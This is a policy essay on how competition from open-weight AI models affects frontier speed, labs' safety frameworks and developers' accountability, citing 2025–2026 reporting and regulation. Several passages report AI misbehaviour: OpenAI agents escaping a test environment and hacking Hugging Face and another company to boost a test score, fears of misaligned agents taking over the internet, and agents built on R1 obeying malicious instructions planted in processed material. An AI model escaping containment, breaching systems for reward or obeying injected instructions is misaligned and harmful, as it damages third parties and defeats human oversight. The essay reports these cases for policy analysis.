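### When the frontier began to move

Amodei says that more than a decade of evidence supports scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers use more computing power. This trend therefore began long before cheap open models competed for paying customers. Developers of closed models also competed with each other before they faced competition from open ones. When ChatGPT alarmed Google in late 2022, no open-weight model performed nearly as well.

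| Pressure | When it appeared | If every Chinese model were closed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed rivals | By late 2022, with Google's reaction to ChatGPT | Unchanged |
| Investors | By 2019 in private funding, 2026 in public offerings | Mostly unchanged |
| Rivalry with China | By October 2022, with American limits on chip exports | Mostly unchanged |
| AI-assisted research | Growing gradually, with large effects reported in 2026 | Unchanged |
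| Open-weight competition | From 2023, with a much larger share of use in 2026 | Weaker, especially on price |

The timing test is less decisive for the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that open models had been only about three months behind on average since January 2023, so they were already close when the frontier sped up. But they had been about that close for more than a year, and steady pressure doesn't explain a sudden change well. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and also describes it as stable for several years. Reasoning models are a better explanation, and OpenAI introduced them when no open model had the same ability.

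In the first half of 2026, the four leading closed developers lost more than half of their share of OpenRouter's tokens, yet the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at its usual rate. If losing users to open models quickly sped up research, the score should have risen faster. But research may take longer than six months to respond, and OpenRouter is a small part of the market, so this is rough evidence against only a fast and large effect.

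### If every Chinese model were closed

This may partly come true. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models closed. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Beijing is moving towards a system in which companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. But Moonshot published the weights of K3 in July and released the open-weight K3.1 Pro in November.

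The rivalry over capability would largely continue after such a change. American developers and officials who fear falling behind China would have the same reason to hurry, and perhaps a stronger one, since they would know less about how good the Chinese models were.

Without open weights, the commercial pressure would be weaker. Tech Policy Press points out that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve users while training their next models. Moonshot had this problem after launching K3. Publishing the weights gets around this problem because American hosts can run the model on their own chips, and competition between hosts keeps the price low. Open weights also win over customers who would never send their data to a company in China.

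A closed Chinese model would probably take fewer customers from Anthropic or OpenAI than an open one of the same quality does. If Chinese developers closed their models, customers could still use the open models that Meta, Nvidia and Amazon publish. But the best free alternative would be noticeably worse, because Amazon's Ergo was much further behind the frontier at release than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The case that open weights are secondary

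The developers' own conduct is probably the best evidence for this view. OpenAI reorganised its priorities in response to Gemini 3 but is not known to have done so for any open model. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Companies rarely defend competitors they see as a threat to their survival. The letter is only suggestive evidence, however, because OpenAI and Google publish open models themselves and Nvidia supplies much of the industry with chips.

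Rivals may also find it hard to win over Anthropic's large customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the cost of switching lasts. Claude Code is built into customers' systems for testing software and complying with regulations, and an open model does not replace that integration. A developer with this protection has less need to move faster than cheap rivals.

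Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues that if customers keep paying for the best models, free substitutes are little threat, so critics cannot say both that the frontier is very valuable and that open weights will end investment in it. This is slightly too simple, because some customers will pay and others will leave. A developer can lose enough customers to feel pressure while those who stay still make the next model worth building. An open rival should speed up research the most in that middle case.

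### The case that open weights still matter

Open models set the minimum quality that customers will pay for. Without them, a developer could keep selling last year's model at well above running cost to the many customers who don't need the best one. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a closed model that led a year ago is now about 14 points behind, while an open model with a four-month lag is only about five points behind. The closed model is therefore worse than one anyone can download, and its owner has to offer something newer or cut the price.

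Customers are aware of this alternative. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential", and that some open models were as good as expensive ones. He is only one executive, though, and a developer can respond to customers like him with a small, cheap model instead of a better frontier one, as OpenAI did with Luna. That would speed up product releases and price cuts but have little effect on how fast the best model improves.

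Pressure from open models matters most if the closed developers want to slow down. As long as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are racing one another, each has to improve anyway, and open models add little pressure. But a few companies can agree to slow down, openly or tacitly. In the release-timing simulation by Zhang and colleagues, two developers that maximised their joint profit released models less often than two that competed. Such an agreement can't cover everyone with a copy of an open model. If the closed developers paused and open models kept improving at their present speed, the open models would catch up in four to six months.

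This matters for safety as well as profit. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow the frontier alone and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. Open-weight developers would then have to join the agreement or remain too far behind to matter. We can't tell from companies' past behavior how strong this effect would be, because the closed developers have not yet slowed down.

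The four-to-six-month estimate is probably too short, though, because followers learn from leaders. If the closed developers stopped releasing better models, Chinese laboratories would have nothing new to distill and would have to find the next advances themselves, with far fewer chips. Leading Chinese founders reportedly think their shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind. A pause might therefore last from a few months to a couple of years before open models hurt the closed developers' business, depending on how much of their progress the Chinese laboratories have made on their own.

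## Does competition from open models change safety decisions?

A developer under pressure from a rival can save time on safety work instead of working faster. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require before releasing a model that has them. Most of these rules are voluntary, and the company that wrote them can change them. A developer facing competition may therefore relax its rules because others have none, or keep the rules and rush the tests.

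### What the frameworks allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most explicit about rivals. It has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing a model with High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model with Critical capability could open up unprecedented routes to such harm, and it needs safeguards during development too.

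In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also writes that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks.

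The clause treats open and closed rivals alike, but it is much easier to satisfy when the rival is open. An open-weight model almost always lacks comparable safeguards, because users can remove the ones it came with. Any closed developer that monitors for misuse and blocks a few accounts is already more protective than such a rival. The condition about overall risk is therefore the main remaining constraint.

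The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Otherwise, Anthropic had committed to pausing if its safeguards were not ready.

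Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a clear case of competition changing a written safety rule, but it is weak evidence about open weights, because the argument applies to any competitor and Anthropic's closest ones at the time were OpenAI and Google.

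Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Some safeguards do little for society if only one company applies them. For example, protecting a model's weights from theft achieves little if the thief can download an equally dangerous open-weight model.

Meta's 2025 framework doesn't need an exception, because its main test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Taken literally, this test excludes any outcome that another available model also enables. A dangerous open-weight release could therefore change the test's result without any change to the rules.

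### How marginal risk can lower the bar

These provisions mostly rest on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Suppose criminals carry out 10 serious attacks a year with ordinary tools, and a new open-weight model raises that to 16. Its marginal risk is six attacks a year. A closed developer then finishes a model with the same dangerous ability. If everyone who wants that ability can already download the open model, the closed model adds no attacks, even without safeguards. If the open model had not existed, releasing the closed one without safeguards would have added six attacks a year.

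Safety standards can also fall in small steps. Suppose every developer will release a model if it adds at most two attacks a year to what is already possible. The first release raises the total from 10 to 12, the second raises it to 14, and the fifth raises it to 20. Every developer has kept to its limit, yet the number of attacks has doubled. If they had all measured from the original 10, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

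The choice of baseline therefore matters, and OpenAI uses more than one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, has three risk tiers for most of the dangers it covers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, later open-weight releases cannot change whether a model reaches the tier.

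For hacking, OpenAI's lowest tier includes models whose help is equivalent to "publicly available resources", and those resources improve whenever someone publishes a better model. A model reaches the second tier partly by removing "existing bottlenecks" for attackers, which an open model may already have removed. The top tier depends on what the model itself can do, such as independently finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Competition should therefore affect how OpenAI judges models with moderately dangerous hacking abilities more than how it judges the most dangerous ones.

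A developer with a fixed baseline has to keep blocking requests that a free model will answer, which annoys legitimate customers and may drive some of them to that model. Attackers can switch too, so over time the safeguards may prevent fewer attacks while annoying customers as much as before.

### Why a closed model still adds risk

The closed model usually comes first. If it would add six attacks a year without safeguards, and open models take four months to match it, it adds two attacks before anyone can argue that the ability was available anyway. With a lag of seven months, it adds 3.5. (Four to seven months was AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking skills in July 2026.)

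Releasing the closed model may also help open developers match it sooner. In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Suppose an open model would take 12 months to gain the ability independently, but only four if its makers can train it on a closed model's answers. The closed release then gives attackers eight extra months with the open model, which at six attacks a year means four more attacks. Those attacks would use another company's model, so a developer that counts only misuse of its own product would miss them.

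Safeguards on a closed model also matter because closed and open models reach different people. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. A closed model in a phone app is available to almost anyone, including attackers without the means to download a 1.56-terabyte model.

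This difference is smaller than it looks, because third-party hosts rent out open models cheaply, and once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards, others can share the modified copy. But the developer of a closed model can detect suspicious use and cut off the account. Tse and colleagues note that developers lose this ability when they publish the weights. An attacker who chooses the closed model for convenience is therefore easier to catch, even if the open one is equally capable.

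The spread of dangerous abilities can also give developers a reason to release a closed model sooner. In its April 2026 cybersecurity plan, OpenAI predicted that advanced hacking ability would soon spread beyond a few American laboratories, and argued for giving trusted defenders wide access to AI tools. If attackers will have the ability within months, defenders benefit from having it first.

A head start for defenders works best where they can act quickly. Amodei doubts that broad access generally favours defence. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. A four-month head start would let a company fix many software flaws but would help little against a new virus.

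### Did developers test for less time?

The best-known evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its latest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. The people interviewed blamed competitive pressure, and the report named Meta, Google and xAI as rivals. Of these, only Meta relied mainly on open-weight models at the time.

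OpenAI published the competitor clause four days later. The Decoder noted the close timing, but the clause concerns which safeguards a model needs, and a company could shorten its tests without invoking it.

Shorter tests are not always worse. OpenAI said in the same update that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. A small update to a thoroughly tested model needs less work than GPT-4 did. But automated tests mostly find what their designers thought to look for, so the tester's discovery after two months is still a serious argument against shorter testing.

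The report is good evidence that competition shortened testing at one company, but weak evidence that open models were responsible. DeepSeek's release of R1, less than three months before the report, may have added to the pressure. However, OpenAI was about to release o3, which was as much a response to strong closed reasoning models as to cheap open ones, and no one has published a comparison that separates the two effects.

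### Models held back in 2026

In 2026, the leading developers slowed the release of some of their most dangerous models even though open competition had become much stronger. In April, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. The company gave access only to vetted organisations and gave up sales to everyone else. In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to EM360Tech, these partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic thought the model still needed stronger safeguards before a wider release.

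OpenAI slowed down for a different reason. On 21 July, it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said it had underestimated what the model could do, and did not blame a rush to beat rivals.

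According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were ready, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns.

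OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI began monitoring more of its internal work, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored runs. It said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

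OpenAI did all this within weeks of Moonshot publishing the weights of Kimi K3. If competition from open models made safety delays too damaging for developers to accept, a delay would have been especially damaging then.

The delay was short, however. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, a few days before Fortune (2026) reported on it and about four weeks after the announcement. Even if all of that time was delay, it used up only about a quarter of a four-month lead over open models. Four weeks matter much more against a closed rival whose models are already as capable. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, while OpenAI was still preparing Astra. So a lead of several months over open models leaves room for a delay like this one, and the main competitive risk comes from other closed developers.

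No developer is known to have used a competitor clause because of an open-weight model. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment, so a relaxation under the clause should be visible. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in August, it cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results as its reasons, and the changes made its requirements stricter.

OpenAI may well have had the chance to use the clause. It treated GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, as High in hacking ability. In October, Epoch AI put the open-weight GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on hacking, roughly level with closed models from March or April. An open model had therefore probably reached the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards, but this is an estimate because Epoch AI's measure differs from OpenAI's threshold. A developer could also reason from marginal risk when judging a particular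 model without invoking a formal exception, which outsiders would find much harder to detect.

### Why developers want to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international system that could slow AI development. They wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear losing their lead to China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap and putting advanced abilities beyond anyone's control.

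This evidence links open weights to safety decisions more directly than most. But China could also take the lead with closed models, so only part of the fear concerns open weights.

After R1, Amodei told ChinaTalk that America needed to accelerate. In September 2026, he argued for slowing down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within six to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet. By "pacing" he means taking enough time to make models safe and let outsiders check them, without stopping training altogether. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

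His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

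Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step. Outside evaluators may cause some delay, but this step does not require slower research. The second step limits speed and depends on other companies. This division fits the view that competition constrains safety decisions, at least those that would slow a developer the most.

The second step would leave out most of the strongest open-weight developers, because they are Chinese. If American developers slowed down together, they would lose some of their lead over Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Amodei also proposes stricter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would slow Chinese developers and so leave more time for safety work. These measures would also protect Anthropic's business, although he writes that this has never been his goal.

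Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader has less to lose from a general slowdown than a company trying to catch up. This does not explain why Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, also responded favourably, though they gave up nothing by approving of an essay.

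In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would limit how far AI can take over its own improvement. He reports that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily, and writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If so, competition has not determined all of its decisions. But he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

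OpenAI proposed its own shared limits on 30 November. Its *People must remain in control of the future* describes competition as driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but also argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to a summary on ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and warned that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI has not yet specified the first limit or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

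Some of the companies' staff think these steps fall short. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), employees accuse managers of putting winning the race ahead of safety. Both companies were nevertheless holding these models back for the time being. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

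Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would delay a release without necessarily slowing research, because the developer could still use the model to build the next one. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal-only use would also prevent open-weight developers from distilling the new model, but they would keep catching up with the older models still on sale.

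## Are the makers of open-weight models less accountable?

The leakage claim assumes that people who leave a closed frontier model switch to someone less accountable. That may be true for some parts of accountability (identity, enforceable duties, outside checks, and the power to correct or withdraw a model) but not others. Accountability also differs among closed American developers such as Anthropic, American companies that publish weights, such as Nvidia, Chinese companies that publish weights, such as Moonshot AI, and hosts that sell access to weights someone else has modified.

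### Who is responsible for a model?

Outsiders can identify Moonshot or Z.ai as easily as Anthropic, but responsibility is harder to assign once others have downloaded an open-weight model. Suppose Z.ai publishes a model, a volunteer strips out its safeguards and posts the result under a pseudonym, a host rents out the modified version, and one of the host's customers uses it to write malware. A closed developer would have trained the model, set its safeguards, run it and taken the customer's money, but here those roles are split among Z.ai, the volunteer and the host. Tse and colleagues write that it is not yet settled who is responsible when someone modifies open weights for harmful purposes.

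Licences do little to fix this. Restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Özcan and colleagues also mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence forbade it. Developers can hide a fingerprint in the weights, and it survives some modification, but it identifies the original developer, who was already known, and not the person who removed the safeguards.

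Responsibility can be just as unclear inside a company. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI law, calls for developers of the most capable models to decide who oversees, owns and monitors risks, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This applies equally to open and closed developers, but not to volunteers.

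### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, including by download, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists a provider's basic duties, which are to have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the model's training content, keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

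Open-source models can be exempt from the last three duties, but publishing weights is not enough to qualify. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains that a model does not qualify if its licence allows only non-commercial use or requires a further licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

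A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the base model of R1, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. So even a model close to OpenAI's o1 fell below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below it, but this isn't automatic. Newer models are larger, and one that uses 100 billion parameters per token crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

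Below the threshold, a foreign developer with a qualifying open model is exempt from appointing a European representative, so the regulator has no local contact for the companies that are hardest to reach.

Most modified models are also exempt. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For R1's base model, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Retraining it on a million examples of a thousand tokens each takes about 2.2 × 10²⁰, or one five-thousandth as much, and removing safeguards can take far fewer examples. However, the guidelines are not binding. Tse and colleagues describe the Code's test as whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a model's safeguards might meet that test.

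### How Europe enforces it

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, examine a model, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If Anthropic earned revenue for a year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which would be difficult to collect if the company had no European assets.

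The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received requests. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that these providers came from several regions, but the Commission has not published the list. So outsiders cannot tell whether it has pursued Moonshot or DeepSeek as firmly as OpenAI. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) adds that one set of questions, on copyright and transparency, was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks.

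The office is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The office will probably concentrate on the largest companies, most of which develop closed models.

European lawmakers amended the Act in May 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, shows that they mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI in regulated products. Enforcement against general-purpose models began on schedule. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, including the original R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

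The law also has a gap that favours closed developers. Most duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and 虎嗅网 argues that a model still in internal testing, like the ones that hacked Hugging Face, may fall outside them. The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, but legal experts dispute whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model can't argue that the model is still in internal testing, because its weights have already been released.

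### American and Chinese rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It has no exemption for open weights and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a frontier developer.

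New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A newer Illinois law also covers the development of models, 虎嗅网 notes. The federal government has pushed the other way. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites a December 2025 executive order meant to protect companies from differing state laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

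Federal commitments are voluntary. A June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, six companies signed the White House Accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as press ahead and "police yourselves". The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Accord does not separate open from closed developers, since its signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which publish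 strong open models, but it includes no Chinese companies.

China's Interim Measures of 2023 also cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues find that they deal mainly with controlling content, intellectual property and users' rights, and say less about testing for unexpected behavior. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore have substantial duties at home and almost none towards a foreigner who downloads its weights. (Beijing's planned security reviews of frontier models could change this.)

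The table shows which rules apply to whom at the end of 2026.

| Rule | Closed US developer | US open-weight developer | Chinese open-weight developer | Host of modified weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, below 10²⁵ operations | All basic duties | Copyright policy and training summary, if the licence qualifies | Same as for a US open-weight developer | Usually none |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Basic duties plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Same | Same, but harder to enforce | Usually none |
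| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same on paper, but hard to enforce | Usually none |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, from January 2027 | Same | Same on paper, but hard to enforce | Usually none |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, SpaceX | Meta, Nvidia | No signatories | No signatories |
| China's Interim Measures | Only for public services in China | Only for public services in China | For public services in China, not for downloads abroad | Only for public services in China |

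The host's column has the fewest entries. Yet Tse and colleagues argue that once weights are public, hosts and download platforms are the main places where anyone can still check customers' identities and watch for misuse. A host can do this as well as a closed developer can, but these rules rarely require it to.

### Who can check the work?

Open weights let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments and test the developer's claims without asking permission. Researchers can also retrain the model to find out what an attacker could make it do, which ordinary access to a closed model does not allow. Tse and colleagues treat such tests as necessary before an open release, because questioning a model without retraining it shows only the minimum it can do.

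Outsiders need a closed developer's cooperation to scrutinize its models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. The great advantage of these checks is that they can come early enough to prevent harm, whereas public scrutiny of open weights begins after release. But the developer largely decides what the testers get, and few outsiders see a model that it keeps for internal use. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports.

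CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to conduct its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, so its choice of tests deserves some scrutiny, but anyone can repeat them. The American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which suggests that R1's weak safeguards reflect how DeepSeek trained the model more than its decision to publish the weights. An attacker can still remove gpt-oss's safeguards by retraining it.

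Later evaluations cover more companies. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and Hedlin links to the result when warning that China may spread "more dangerous models" around the world. Foreign governments have tested several Chinese open models, including Kimi K3, which Britain and the United States tested jointly. The models' makers had no duty to act on the results.

Developers' practices vary widely. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found it still weaker than the closed o3. Z.ai, citing the risk of misuse, let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before opening wider access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral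 had published only a framework for moderating inputs.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the best-known scorecard, has outside experts grade companies' safety practices on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Company | Country | Main models in 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Closed | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | US | Mostly closed | 2.10 | 2.31 |
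| Google DeepMind | US and UK | Mostly closed | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| xAI | US | Mostly closed | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | China | Mostly open | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Meta | US | Open | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | Open | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | China | Mostly open | not graded | 0.98 |

The four highest scores in December belong to companies with mostly closed models. However, xAI, in fourth place, scored less than half as much as Anthropic, 1.50 points behind it and only 0.19 ahead of Alibaba. Meta, an American company, scored slightly below Z.ai. The index rewards voluntary policies and disclosure, and the institute cautioned in July that Chinese companies rely less on self-regulation because they already face mandatory rules. The scores also predate the strongest open models of 2026, so they provide little evidence of how Moonshot prepared K3.

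### Correcting or withdrawing a model

A closed developer can change a model for every customer at once, or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Open-weight developers such as Nvidia or Moonshot can stop distributing a model's weights and publish a better version, but people who have the old weights can keep using them. When researchers find a flaw in a popular open model, every product built on it may share the flaw until the product's maker chooses to update.

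Regulators cannot fully recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A European Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would end European customers' access to a closed model. It could also stop companies from offering an open-weight model in Europe, but copies on private computers would keep working.

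An open-weight developer has to correct a model before releasing it, and current methods for doing so are limited. Methods that try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after the model was retrained on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way are much more resistant to malicious retraining and perform just as well on unrelated tasks, although a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. They conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Anthropic thinks testing should determine whether open models pose more risk.

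A closed developer that can correct a model can also change its behavior without telling anyone, or retire a version that customers depend on. Someone who has the weights can keep using the same model, and can run it without sending data to its developer. This matters to a hospital with confidential records, or a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment. People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company get less of this protection, because the host sees their data and could run a compressed version of the model without saying so.

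### Openness, country or company?

Meta sells the closed Muse Wonder and gives away Muse Spark Open. Both have the same managers and are subject to the same laws, so the differences between them must come from openness. Meta can close the account of someone who misuses Muse Wonder, but it cannot see who is running Muse Spark Open on their own computer or take the model back. But outsiders can examine Muse Spark Open much more thoroughly than Muse Wonder.

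A developer's accountability depends partly on jurisdiction. Nvidia and Moonshot both publish their weights, but American courts can order Nvidia to hand over documents or pay a penalty, and they have far less power over Moonshot, which is based in Beijing. That would not change if Moonshot stopped publishing weights. It could then monitor its users, but it would answer to Chinese authorities for what it found, and foreign governments could no longer examine the model freely. Foreigners might therefore be less able to check a closed Chinese model than an open one.

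Testing and disclosure vary mostly by company, rather than by openness or country. Openness does not explain why Anthropic scored more than twice as high as xAI, and Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.3 in stages.

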